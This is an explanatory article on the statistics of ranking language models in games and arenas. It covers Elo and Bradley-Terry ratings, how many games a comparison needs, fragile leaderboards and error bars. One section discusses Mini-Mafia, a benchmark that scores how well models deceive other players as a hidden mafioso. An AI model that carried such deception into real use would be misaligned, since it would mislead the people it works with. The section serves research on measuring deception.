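Astra, Fable and Gemini 3.8 Flash joined the tournament late and met few opponents. Their intervals are more than twice as wide as those of most other models, mostly because they played fewer deals. Having few opponents adds uncertainty that the intervals don't include, because they are calculated as if one number described a model's strength against everyone. If Astra's style works especially well against Fable, for example, Astra's rating will overstate how well it would do against other opponents.

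The ranking also depends on what counts as success. The models were told to win as many chips as possible, so Shadarevian and colleagues rated them on chips. A ranking by wins favours models that win often but by small amounts, and its rank correlation with the ranking by chips is only 0.77.

The researchers also used identical deals to test the effect of more thinking time. Four models played the same opponents at low and high effort, for a total of 260 paired comparisons. All four won more at high effort, by 0.06 to 0.53 chips per deal, but only the largest gain, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, was significant.

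## How many games it takes to separate two ratings

The card-game tournament rated its models in chips. Most tournaments record only who won, and researchers often convert those records into *Elo ratings*, which Arpad Elo introduced for chess players. A single rating means nothing by itself. The difference d between two players' ratings gives the first player's *expected score*, which is the probability of winning plus half the probability of a draw:

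E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A 50-point rating lead gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−50/400)), or 57.1%. A player who wins 70% of its games against an opponent is 147 points stronger.

The *Bradley-Terry model* uses the same curve. It gives each player one fixed strength θ, and the probability that player i beats player j is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

One unit of θ equals 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the games at once to find the strengths that make the observed results most probable, while Elo goes through the games one at a time and adjusts the ratings after each.

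### Equal records with unequal Elo ratings

After each game, a player's Elo rating changes by K × (S − E). S is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K is a step size the researcher chooses. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. Suppose A and B both start at 1,500, K is 32, and A wins the first three games and loses the next three.

| Game | A's expected score | Result | A's new rating | B's new rating |
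|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | A wins | 1,516.0 | 1,484.0 |
| 2 | 54.6% | A wins | 1,530.5 | 1,469.5 |
| 3 | 58.7% | A wins | 1,543.7 | 1,456.3 |
| 4 | 62.3% | B wins | 1,523.8 | 1,476.2 |
| 5 | 56.8% | B wins | 1,505.6 | 1,494.4 |
| 6 | 51.6% | B wins | 1,489.1 | 1,510.9 |

A finishes 22 points behind B, although each won three games. A was the favourite in all three games it lost, so it lost more points in them than it had gained from its wins. If A had alternated wins and losses, starting with a win, it would have finished only 7 points behind. A Bradley-Terry fit ignores the order of the games and gives the two players equal ratings, because the probability of three wins and three losses is proportional to p³(1 − p)³, which is largest at p = ½.

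Elo gives more weight to recent games, which makes sense for chess players because they improve and decline. The skill of a fixed version of a language model doesn't change, so the extra weight only adds noise, and more games don't remove it. If two equal players play each other with a step size of 32, the difference between their ratings will fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 75 points however long they play. A Bradley-Terry fit to 21 games estimates the difference equally precisely.

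In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 games between two models and then shuffled the order of the results. When the better model's true win rate was at least 60%, the Elo ratings were stable. When it was close to 50%, ratings based on a single order often crossed, and larger step sizes made this worse. They recommend averaging the ratings over at least 100 random orders.

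Averaging ratings over many random game orders can still rank two models incorrectly. In one of the paper's simulations, A beat B 75% of the time, B beat C 51% of the time, and A never played C. With a step size of 1 and 100 random orders, C's average rating was 1,361 and B's was 1,343, whereas the true win rates imply about 1,332 for C and 1,339 for B. All three models had started at 1,400, and C's rating was still falling when the games ran out. The standard errors were only about half a point because they measured only the variation between orders.

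### What 356 games and 380 games promise

The number of games needed to separate two ratings matters in *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026), a study of strategic reasoning in which seven language models played 1,855 games of five types. In Strategic Claim, players bluff about a hidden number. In Text-Dixit, one player gives a clue to a scene and predicts how confident the other will be in guessing it. The other three were a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, a word-matching game, and an auction that served as a control. Each of the 28 pairings, seven of which matched a model with itself, played each type of game 10 to 18 times.

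The first version of the paper used Elo ratings with a step size of 32. A corrected version applied Bradley-Terry ratings to the same recorded games, and this alone changed some findings. Across the seven models, the correlation between ratings in Text-Dixit and in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 0.72 to 0.39.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculate that detecting a 50-point difference from the games between two models takes 356 games. They use *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how often an observed average can be far from the true one. For n independent games with a true win rate p and an observed win rate p̂,

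P(|p̂ − p| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

They round a 50-point lead to a win rate of 57.2%, so ε is 0.072. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives e^(−2nε²) = 1/40, and therefore

n = ln 40 / (2ε²) = 3.689 / (2 × 0.072²) = 355.8,

or 356 whole games. (The unrounded win rate would give 362.)

With this many games, the observed win rate will be within 7.2 percentage points of the true one at least 95% of the time, but the researchers could still miss a 50-point rating lead. Suppose they report a difference only when the observed win rate is more than 7.2 percentage points from 50%. A player with a true win rate of 57.2% will pass that limit only about half the time, because its observed rate is as likely to fall below the true rate as above it.

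The usual calculation of power asks how many games give an ordinary 5% test an 80% chance of detecting the lead. With a normal approximation, the observed win rate must be 1.96 standard errors above one half to be significant, and the true rate must be another 0.84 standard errors higher for 80% of matches to reach that point:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]².

For p = 0.571, this gives about 380 games.

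| Calculation for a 50-point lead | Games | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, accuracy only | 356 | The observed win rate is within 7.2 points of the true one at least 95% of the time |
| Normal approximation | about 380 | A 5% test detects the lead about 80% of the time |
| Hoeffding, accuracy and detection | about 980 | At most 5% false positives and at least an 80% chance of detecting the lead |

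The first two numbers are close only by coincidence. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any number of games and any results between 0 and 1, so its bound must cover worse cases than a series of wins and losses. With 356 games, the observed win rate of two equal players would be off by more than 7.2 points only about 0.7% of the time, not 5%. This looser bound raises the number of games by roughly as much as leaving out a detection requirement lowers it. An ordinary 5% test on 356 games would detect the 50-point lead about 77% of the time.

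The number of games rises steeply as the difference shrinks. Halving the lead roughly quadruples the games.

| Lead in Elo points | Expected score | Games for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76.0% | 27 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 98 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 |
| 25 | 53.6% | 1,520 |

The longest series in the study, 18 games, was far too short to detect a 50-point rating difference. One model would have to win at least 14 of the 18 games for the result to be significant, and a model with a 50-point advantage does that only 6% of the time. A 14–4 score corresponds to a lead of 218 points, so any significant result would make the advantage look more than four times as large as it was.

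### Pooling the games against other opponents

Pechon-Elkins and Chun reply that their ratings don't rest on single pairings. Each model played more than 100 games in total, and the ratings combine its results against all opponents. This is a good argument if the Bradley-Terry model is right, because A's and B's games against C then provide evidence about how A compares with B.

The gain is easy to calculate for models of similar strength. Suppose every pair plays 14 games, the middle of the study's range. A and B's own 14 games count in full. Their games against C compare them indirectly, through the difference between two results that each contain luck. That difference has twice the variance of a direct result, so C's games are worth only seven direct games. Seven models leave five such common opponents, and the total is

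14 + 5 × 7 = 49 games.

Pooling therefore makes the comparison 3.5 times as informative as the direct games alone, but the equivalent of 49 games is still far below the 380 needed. The standard error of the difference between two ratings is about 50 points, so a true difference of 50 points would be significant only about 17% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take 109 games per pairing, or nearly 2,300 games for each type of game, while the whole study had 1,855 games across five types. The seven pairings of a model with itself don't help, because they provide no information about which model is stronger.

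The paper's error estimates agree with this calculation. Pechon-Elkins and Chun resampled the games and found that the standard deviation of a rating ranged from 9 to 80 points, with a median of 40. If two ratings each have a standard deviation of 40 and their errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 57, so a gap must be about 110 points to be significant.

The first version nevertheless claims that every rating difference above 50 points was significant. In Text-Dixit, GPT-5-mini was rated 1,634 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1,581, with standard deviations of 65 and 53. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the 53-point gap is about 84, and p is about 0.53.

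### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Pooling can also mislead if a single rating can't describe how a model does against every opponent. In poker, for example, a habitual bluffer might beat a cautious player who folds too often. The cautious player might beat one who calls too often, and that player might beat the bluffer. Boubdir and colleagues name rock-paper-scissors and the strategy game StarCraft II as games with cycles like this.

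Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If every pair plays equally often, all three players have an average win rate of 50% and the same Bradley-Terry rating. The ratings therefore predict a 50% win rate in every pairing, which is off by 20 percentage points. Playing more games would make the ratings more precise but would not correct this error.

An uneven schedule can produce a ranking that the true win rates don't support. If A and B play 90 games and the other two pairs play 30 each, with results that exactly match the true win rates, A's rating is 40 points above C's and 81 above B's. These ratings imply that A wins 56% of its games against C, but it actually wins 30%. If A and C play the 90 games instead, C comes first and A comes last. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove the general result that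 without transitivity, Elo ratings depend on who plays whom.

An even schedule doesn't always give the right order either. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) prove in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that if every pairing is equally likely, a Bradley-Terry fit to unlimited games ranks players by their average win rate. That order can be wrong even if there is no cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. A is the better player in both of its matchups, but B gets the top rating because its average win rate is 67.5% and A's is 55%.

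A cycle in the results of a small tournament is weak evidence that the models' strengths form a cycle. If three models are equally strong and each pair plays an odd number of games, so that no match can be tied, chance alone will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Seven equal models form 35 groups of three, so we should expect about nine cycles by chance.

To test for a real cycle, one can add up the log-odds of winning, ln[p/(1 − p)], for A against B, B against C and C against A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this sum is

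(θ_A − θ_B) + (θ_B − θ_C) + (θ_C − θ_A) = 0.

In the 70% cycle it is 3 × 0.847 = 2.54. With n games per pair, its variance is about 3/(n × 0.7 × 0.3), or 14.3/n. For 80% power, the sum must be 2.8 standard errors from zero, which gives

n = 2.8² × 14.3 / 2.54² ≈ 17.

Detecting this cycle takes about 17 games per pair, or a little over 50 in all, if the researcher named the three players in advance. Searching all 35 groups of three with a Bonferroni correction would take about 36 games per pair. Showing that each of the three win rates is separately above 50% would take about 70. If each player led the next by only 50 Elo points, even the test on three players named in advance would need about 130 games per pair. With the 10 to 18 games per pairing in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's study, a researcher could detect a strong cycle among three models chosen beforehand but would probably miss a weak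 one.

Real results often depart from the Bradley-Terry model. Tang and colleagues tested it on eight sets of results, including chess, tennis, Scrabble and human votes between chatbots, and rejected it for all eight. For most sets, they split the games in half, calculated ratings from the first half, and checked whether those ratings helped a Bradley-Terry fit predict the second half. If the model were correct, the ratings should not have helped.

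These tests used between about 60,000 and 13 million games, enough to detect small departures, so rejection doesn't mean that the ratings are useless. Tang and colleagues also compared Elo with a method that predicts each pair's future results from that pair's past win rate. Elo predicted better in five of the six datasets where they ran both. The exception was the card game Hearthstone, where 27 deck types had played an average of more than 4,600 games each.

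Separate win rates for each pairing can describe a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but they need far more data. Seven models have 21 pairings, and a win rate from 14 games has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Predictions based on a single rating per model can be off by several points for every pairing and still be more accurate than that. With so few games, pooling all the results into single ratings usually predicts better, though the error bars on those ratings leave out any error from assuming that one number per model is enough.

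### Ratings based on moves the models never made

More games would not have fixed the most serious problem in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's study. When they checked the raw responses for their corrected version, they found that some models often returned an empty answer, typically because the models had used up their output allowance on hidden reasoning. The program then entered a default move and continued the game. In the prisoner's dilemma the default was to defect, and in Strategic Claim it was to claim the lowest number, which can't be a bluff.

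| Model | Game | Moves that were valid | First version's rating | Rank of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Prisoner's dilemma | 21.7% | 1,886 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 | Text-Dixit | 14.0% | 1,681 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 | Strategic Claim | 0.5% | 1,187 | 7 |
| GPT-5-mini | Strategic Claim | 14.0% | 1,258 | 6 |

Kimi K2 finished 320 points ahead of the next model in the prisoner's dilemma, with a standard deviation of only 28. Its opponents mostly cooperated, so defecting against them scored well. Defection was the program's default move, and the rating precisely measured how well that default did rather than how well Kimi K2 played. Resampling the games can't reveal this error, because every resampled set contains the same default moves.

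The defaults also undermine the first version's most striking finding, a correlation of −0.95 between ratings in Text-Dixit and Strategic Claim, which Pechon-Elkins and Chun had interpreted as a trade-off between empathy and adversarial reasoning. The three models with missing answers in Text-Dixit took the top three places there and the bottom three in Strategic Claim. Only four models had enough valid moves in both games, and their correlation is −0.36, with a 95% interval from −0.96 to 0.85. No result from four models could have been significant. In the corrected version, Pechon-Elkins and Chun call the question unanswerable.

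The word-matching game had a different fault. Both players always received the same score, so every game counted as a draw and every model's rating stayed at exactly 1,500. The ratings would have been equal however the models had played, but the first version took them as a sign that the task was trivially easy. The task was in fact easy for the models, since 99.6% of the games with complete answers ended in a match.

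The auction was supposed to show that the other games measured more than general skill. When a model gave no usable bid, the program entered half the item's value to that model, which is the theoretically optimal bid. Nearly 89% of Kimi K2's auction answers were unusable, so these default bids made it score as an almost perfect bidder.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also withdrew their claim that the models learned to bluff at the theoretically correct rate. The first version compared an observed rate of 35% for players with low hidden numbers with a prediction of 34%. In an exact solution of the game, the correct rate for those players is two-thirds. One-third is the correct rate across all hidden numbers, so the first version matched two different quantities. In valid answers, the rate in the last two rounds was 51.5%.

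The paper's central measure, λ, did no better. It comes from a theory called *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players choose moves with higher payoffs more often but not always. A λ of zero means random play, and higher values mean that payoffs influence choices more strongly. Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested how well λ predicted bluffing in games they had not used to estimate it. For every model with reliable answers, the model's overall bluff rate predicted bluffing at least as well. The data therefore don't support using λ to measure strategic reasoning.

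The differences in bluffing rates are much better supported. With low hidden numbers, GPT-4o mini bluffed in 11% of 375 decisions and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 73% of 649. Treating each game as one observation would widen the intervals around those rates, but not nearly enough to make them overlap, because the rates are 62 percentage points apart.

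## How often a small sample finds the same winner

Researchers with thousands of results can check how many they need for a ranking. They rank the players on a small random sample and see whether the same player comes first as in the full data. Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Interactive Visual Intelligence* with PlaySuite, a benchmark in which 14 freely downloadable models play video games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse.

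The main collection has 5,630 *titles* from itch.io, a website for independent games. A title is one video game, which a model could play many times. Each run covers five minutes of game time, or roughly 100 actions. Another AI model identifies events in the recording, such as a higher score, a new area or a victory screen. Fixed rules convert these events into a progress score from 0 (none) to 4 (completed). Across all the titles, Qwen3-Omni had the highest average score, 0.84, followed by Qwen2.5-VL with 0.82. The next three models had 0.71, 0.71 and 0.70.

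Varghese and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of titles, ranked the models on each sample, and compared the result with the full ranking. They report top-three figures for only two sample sizes.

| Titles in the sample | Median rank correlation with the full ranking | Same model first | Same top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.846 | 49.0% | – |
| 200 | 0.937 | 55.5% | 26.0% |
| 500 | 0.969 | 70.0% | – |
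| 2,000 | 0.987 | 87.5% | 45.5% |

The paper doesn't state how many samples were drawn. All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which is what 200 samples of each size would give. With 200 samples, each percentage would have a margin of error of up to seven points, so the rise from 49.0% to 55.5% could be chance.

### A rank correlation of 0.988 with the wrong winner

A sample of 50 titles gives a ranking that looks much like the full one, yet it has the wrong winner about half the time. The two facts are compatible because a rank correlation gives first place no special weight. The usual version, Spearman's, is

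ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two rankings of ten models differ only in that the top two have swapped places, d is 1 for each of those models and 0 for the rest. The correlation is 1 − 12/990, or 0.988.

With 14 models, the same swap leaves the correlation at 0.996. If the best model drops to third and the two behind it move up, Σd² is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the correlation is 0.987, which is also the median for samples of 2,000 titles.

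The correlation is high because most of the 91 pairs of models are easy to put in order. The last model, ShowUI, averaged 0.43, and a few hundred titles are enough to separate that from the leader's 0.841. First place is harder to determine because the second model averaged 0.822, and the gaps that decide third place are even smaller. If samples always had the right top two and third place were chosen at random from the next three models, they would match the full top three 33% of the time. Samples of 2,000 titles matched it 45.5% of the time.

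### How certain the full ranking is

The test treats the full ranking as the right answer, but a sample of 2,000 titles contains 36% of the titles used to produce that ranking. The sample is therefore partly compared with itself, which makes the agreement look better than it would be with a new collection.

The published figures allow a rough correction. Let s be the standard deviation, from title to title, of the difference between the top two models' scores. In a sample of n titles out of N, their gap varies around the full gap with a standard error of

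s × √(1/n − 1/N).

The standard error is zero when n equals N, because the sample is then the whole collection. Samples of 2,000 titles found the same winner as the full collection 87.5% of the time. If only the top two models were in contention, this rate implies that the full-collection gap of 0.019 is 1.15 standard errors, which makes s about 0.92. The same calculation for samples of 500 titles gives an s of 0.85.

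With s at 0.9, the lead measured on all 5,630 titles has a standard error of 0.9/√5,630 = 0.012 as an estimate for games of this kind. The lead is about 1.6 standard errors (p ≈ 0.11), so even the full collection isn't enough to tell which of the two models is better. The same two models also finished first and second on a separate set of 104 games written in Python, scoring 1.26 and 1.18. With so few titles, that gap is less than one standard error if scores there vary by about as much.

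### New titles or repeated runs

One model may be better at puzzles and another at shooting games, in which case the gap between them depends on which titles the researchers chose. Drawing different titles tests how much that choice matters, which replaying the same title can't do because it only averages out the luck of individual runs.

Let τ² be the variance in the gap that comes from the titles and ω² the variance that comes from the runs. With G titles and R runs of each, the variance of the average gap is

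τ²/G + ω²/(GR).

Running each title more times shrinks only the second term. Suppose each source accounts for half of the title-to-title variance in PlaySuite, so both are about 0.4, and a researcher can do 2,000 runs per model.

| Design | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|
| 2,000 titles, one run each | 0.020 |
| 200 titles, ten runs each | 0.047 |
| 200 titles, unlimited runs | 0.045 |

Replaying is still the right choice for a claim about only those 200 titles. The standard error for that claim is 0.014, since the choice of titles no longer matters. The even split in this example is a guess, because Varghese and colleagues report no repeated runs of the same title.

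The paper's follow-up experiments, such as testing whether examples in the prompt help, use a fixed set of 200 titles. This is reasonable because they compare averages over several models on the same titles and don't need to find a winner.

### Removing two votes out of 57,477

Random samples show what usually happens when some of the data are missing. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looks for the worst case, a small set of results whose removal changes the winner.

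Most of their data come from platforms such as Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers to the same prompt. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the votes into ratings, as it does with game results. For comparison, they also tested professional basketball and tennis results.

| Data | Judge | Results removed | Total results | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
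| NBA basketball | – | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 | 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 | 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

In five of the seven sets of language-model votes, removing less than 0.3% of them was enough to change the winner.

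There are too many possible sets of results to check each one. Chatbot Arena's votes form 1.65 billion pairs, and there are about 10⁷¹ ways to choose 17 of the basketball games. Huang and colleagues therefore give each result a weight of 1 and calculate how fast the leader's margin would change if that weight began to fall. This rate is the result's *influence*. They assume that removing several results changes the margin by the sum of their influences, which is a first-order Taylor approximation. Then they remove the results that favour the leader most and refit the ratings.

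Suppose model A wins 520 of 1,000 games against model B. Its Bradley-Terry lead is ln(520/480) = 0.080. Removing one of A's wins lowers the lead by about 1/520, or 0.0019, so by the approximation, removing 42 wins would reverse it. The exact number is 41, which leaves B ahead by 480 to 479.

The second fit is exact, so every change of winner in the table is real. But the method tries only the sets that the approximation suggests, so a smaller set might also work, and a ranking that passes the test might still be fragile. Checking about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

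When there are many models, the most influential results tend to be upsets, because upsets contradict the ratings most strongly. Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena moved one version of GPT-4 ahead of another. Both votes were losses by the version that moved up, to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

### What a fragile first place means

If one player leads another by k wins, removing about k of the leader's wins reverses the lead. When the players are equally strong, the difference between their wins over N games has a standard deviation of √N. Removing about z√N of the leader's wins, or a fraction z/√N of all the games, therefore erases a lead of z standard errors.

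| Games | Removals that reverse a lead with p = 0.05 | Share of games |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 62 | 6.2% |
| 10,000 | 196 | 2.0% |
| 100,000 | 620 | 0.62% |

The last row would count as fragile by Huang and colleagues' 1% standard, even though the lead is significant. By the same standard, the ranking in Payne's small tournament of nuclear crises would not count as fragile, even though it could easily be due to chance. Removing two of Claude's three wins over GPT-5.2 makes their Bradley-Terry ratings equal, and removing all three puts GPT-5.2 first. Those three games are 17% of the 18 between different models, a far larger share than it takes to change any ranking in Huang and colleagues' table. The share of results removed therefore can't be compared between data sets of very different sizes.

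The share of results removed is also not a probability of error, because Huang and colleagues' method picks results that favour the leader. Removing 17 basketball games at random would be very unlikely to change the top team. A change of winner doesn't show that the removed results were mistakes, or that the player in second place is better. Leaving out two votes because they decide the ranking would bias it.

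The absolute number of removals is more informative. Even if only 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes affected which version of GPT-4 was ahead, luck would typically shift the balance of those votes by about 24. A lead that depends on two votes is much smaller than that, so the data don't show which version was better.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses carefully designed questions and expert judges. The experts can't be the whole explanation, since MT-bench was also fairly robust with a language model as the judge. The gap between the top models may matter more, because a wide gap makes a ranking robust even when the individual votes are no more reliable. In the human votes, MT-bench's top two were GPT-4 and Claude-v1, from different companies, while Chatbot Arena's were two versions of the same model.

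### Different instructions, different ranking

Adding titles or votes doesn't help if the winner depends on how the researchers set up the test. The PlaySuite rankings above come from runs in which the models saw only the current screen. Varghese and colleagues also ran all the titles with the last three screens and actions in the prompt. Qwen3-Omni then fell from first place to seventh, and Gemma-4-26B came first with 1.02. The two full rankings have a rank correlation of about 0.48, well below the median of 0.846 for samples of only 50 titles (1% of the total), so adding this history changed the order much more than using so few titles did.

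Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, tested the effect of instructions in Mini-Mafia, a short game of hidden roles. The mafioso first kills one of two villagers, and a detective knows who did it. The three surviving players then talk for two rounds and vote on whom to arrest. The mafioso wins by avoiding arrest.

To measure deception, Costa and Vicente had ten models play the mafioso against five different opponents. Each opponent was one model playing both the detective and the villager, and each pairing played 100 games. They also tested a version with the general instructions cut from about 800 words to 12, and another with the same short instructions and eight rounds of discussion instead of two.

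The deception scores under the original instructions had a correlation of 0.5 ± 0.2 with those from each of the other versions. The two versions with short instructions had a correlation of 0.6 ± 0.2 with each other, which reflects the length of the discussion rather than the wording. One caption in the paper describes the rankings as "highly consistent", but the main text describes the correlations as only moderately positive.

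Costa and Vicente don't say how many models this test included or how they calculated the ± 0.2. If the test included all ten, the 95% intervals for both correlations run from below zero to almost 0.9, so the instructions might have changed the order almost completely or hardly at all.

Luck in the games would also lower the correlation, even if the instructions had no effect. Against Mistral 7B, the ten models won between 35 and 59 of their 100 games as mafioso. The variance of those totals is 40, and chance alone would give about 25, so 15/40 of the variance reflects real differences. Repeating the same 1,000 games with the same instructions would therefore give an expected correlation of about 0.37. The same calculation gives 0.86 against GPT-4.1 Mini, where the models' results differed more, and 0.92 for all five opponents together. If the test of instructions used only one opponent,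 which is unclear from the paper, luck could account for much of the drop to 0.5, and running the original version twice would have shown how much.

The best deceiver also changed with the opponent. DeepSeek V3.1 won the most games against three opponents, and Grok 3 Mini won the most against the other two. The winner led by one to six games out of 100, which is less than one standard error in every case.

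### Reporting a ranking without a clear winner

Researchers can report a range of ranks for each model, group the models into tiers, or estimate each model's probability of being the best, instead of numbering them from 1 to 10. The table gives each model's range of ranks and probability of being the best, based on Costa and Vicente's published win counts added up across all five opponents.

| Model as mafioso | Wins (of 500) | Rank interval | Probability of being best |
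|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 199 | 1–5 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 186 | 1–6 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 178 | 1–6 | 5% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 177 | 1–6 | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 163 | 1–8 | under 1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 142 | 2–9 | practically none |
| Mistral 7B | 133 | 5–10 | practically none |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 126 | 5–10 | practically none |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 105 | 6–10 | practically none |
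| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 7–10 | practically none |

The *rank intervals* come from comparing all 45 pairs of models with a Bonferroni correction. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better, and its worst rank is ten minus the number significantly worse. For example, no model is significantly better than Gemini and two are significantly worse, so its interval is 1 to 8. There is at most about a 5% chance that at least one of the ten intervals misses its model's true rank.

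These intervals are wide because 500 games per model can settle so little. They are also sensitive to single games, since one more win can make a comparison significant and move a model by a whole rank. Chatbot Arena's operators publish a ranking based on confidence intervals, which Huang and colleagues found to be fragile too. On some platforms, removing a small share of the votes was enough to make a sole leader lose that status.

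Tiers are easier to read, but the data don't provide the boundaries they need. DeepSeek isn't significantly better than Gemini, and Gemini isn't significantly better than GPT-5 Mini, but DeepSeek is significantly better than GPT-5 Mini. Any boundary between these three would separate two models that don't differ significantly. It is safer to define only a top tier of every model that is not significantly worse than the leader, which here includes five models.

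The *probability of being best* is the most useful number for choosing one model. It comes from repeatedly drawing a plausible true win rate for each model and counting how often each model has the highest. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that all win rates were equally plausible before the tournament. DeepSeek is much more likely than Grok to be the best model, which the rank intervals don't show because they include first place for both.

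This probability doesn't measure how much the choice of model matters. By the estimate above, Qwen3-Omni has about a 94% probability of being better than Qwen2.5-VL at games like those in PlaySuite, but its lead is only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 4. It also needed 105.5 hours of graphics-processor time per 1,000 titles, compared with 59.9 for Qwen2.5-VL.

None of these methods accounts for a change of instructions or opponents. In Mini-Mafia, DeepSeek won 39 more games than Grok against three of the opponents but 17 fewer against the other two. A tournament with more opponents like those two could easily have put Grok ahead.

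## Two proposals for error bars and how they fare with few games

To put an error bar on a win rate, a researcher has to decide what would change if someone held the tournament again. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes treating the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The score then estimates the average over that population, and the error bar covers both the luck of which questions came up and the luck in the model's answers. (This is Evan Miller of Anthropic, not the Miller who wrote with Cameron about clustering.)

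Questions often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of the paper, recommends clustering standard errors on the "unit of randomization", which is whatever the researcher drew independently. That unit is the passage in a reading test and usually the game in a tournament. If several games share a scenario, the unit is the scenario, and if the models replay deals, it is the deal.

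Miller acknowledges that the population is hypothetical. If a researcher writes seven tense crises by hand, the error bar applies only to other crises written the same way.

### Clustered standard errors for six games

Suppose a model plays six games of ten turns each and takes 9, 8, 7, 3, 2 and 1 aggressive turns. That is 30 out of 60, or 50%. If the turns were independent, the standard error would be √(0.5 × 0.5/60) = 0.065, and the 95% interval would run from 37% to 63%.

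Apart from a tiny difference in the divisor, Miller's clustered standard error is

SE = (1/n) × √[Σ_c (Σ_i (s_ic − s̄))²],

where s_ic is the score of turn i in game c, s̄ is the overall average and n is the number of turns. For each game, one adds up the turns' deviations from the average and squares the total. In the first game, nine turns are 0.5 above the average and one is 0.5 below it, for a total of 4. The six totals are 4, 3, 2, −2, −3 and −4, their squares add up to 58, and the standard error is √58/60 = 0.127. The interval now runs from 25% to 75%.

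Squaring a game's total multiplies every turn's deviation by every other turn's deviation in that game. If the turns are unrelated, these products cancel on average and leave roughly the ordinary standard error. If turns in the same game resemble each other, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The formula therefore doesn't need a separate estimate of the correlation within games.

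Miller compared the two standard errors for Anthropic's models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H include several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same mathematics questions in several languages.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
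| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

An interval for DROP calculated without grouping questions by passage would be a third as wide as it should be. But even the smallest of these tests has 250 groups, while a tournament may have only six games.

### Planning the number of games

Miller also recommends calculating in advance how many questions a comparison needs. For two models that answer the same questions, an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ with a 5% test requires

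n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

Here ω² is the variance across questions of the true difference between the models. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances due to chance when a model answers the same question repeatedly, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of times each model answers it. In Miller's main example, ω² is 1/9, σ_A² and σ_B² are zero, and δ is three percentage points. This gives 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000.

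The formula also gives the smallest difference that a fixed number of questions can detect. If σ_A² and σ_B² are both 1/6, which Miller derives for right-or-wrong answers to questions of evenly spread difficulty, 198 questions can detect a difference of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. For 20 shared deals, the same assumptions give 42 points with one play per deal and 24 points with ten. A researcher who did this calculation before a small tournament would often find that the tournament could detect only very large differences.

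### An interval of zero width

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) agree that AI evaluations need error bars, but object to calculating them this way for small samples. The method relies on the *central limit theorem* (CLT), which says that the average of many independent observations is approximately normally distributed. For a win rate p̂ from n games, it gives the interval

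p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

After a 6–0 match, p̂ is 1 and the standard error is √(1 × 0/6) = 0. The 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%, which would mean the winner could never lose. After a 5–1 match, it runs from 54% to 113%. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results from a tool-use test with 20 questions.

They consider three alternatives. The *Clopper-Pearson interval*, the exact interval used for win rates earlier, tends to be wider than necessary. The *Wilson interval* also uses a normal approximation, but it calculates the standard error from each possible true win rate instead of the observed one. After a sweep of n games, it runs from n/(n + 1.96²) to 1.

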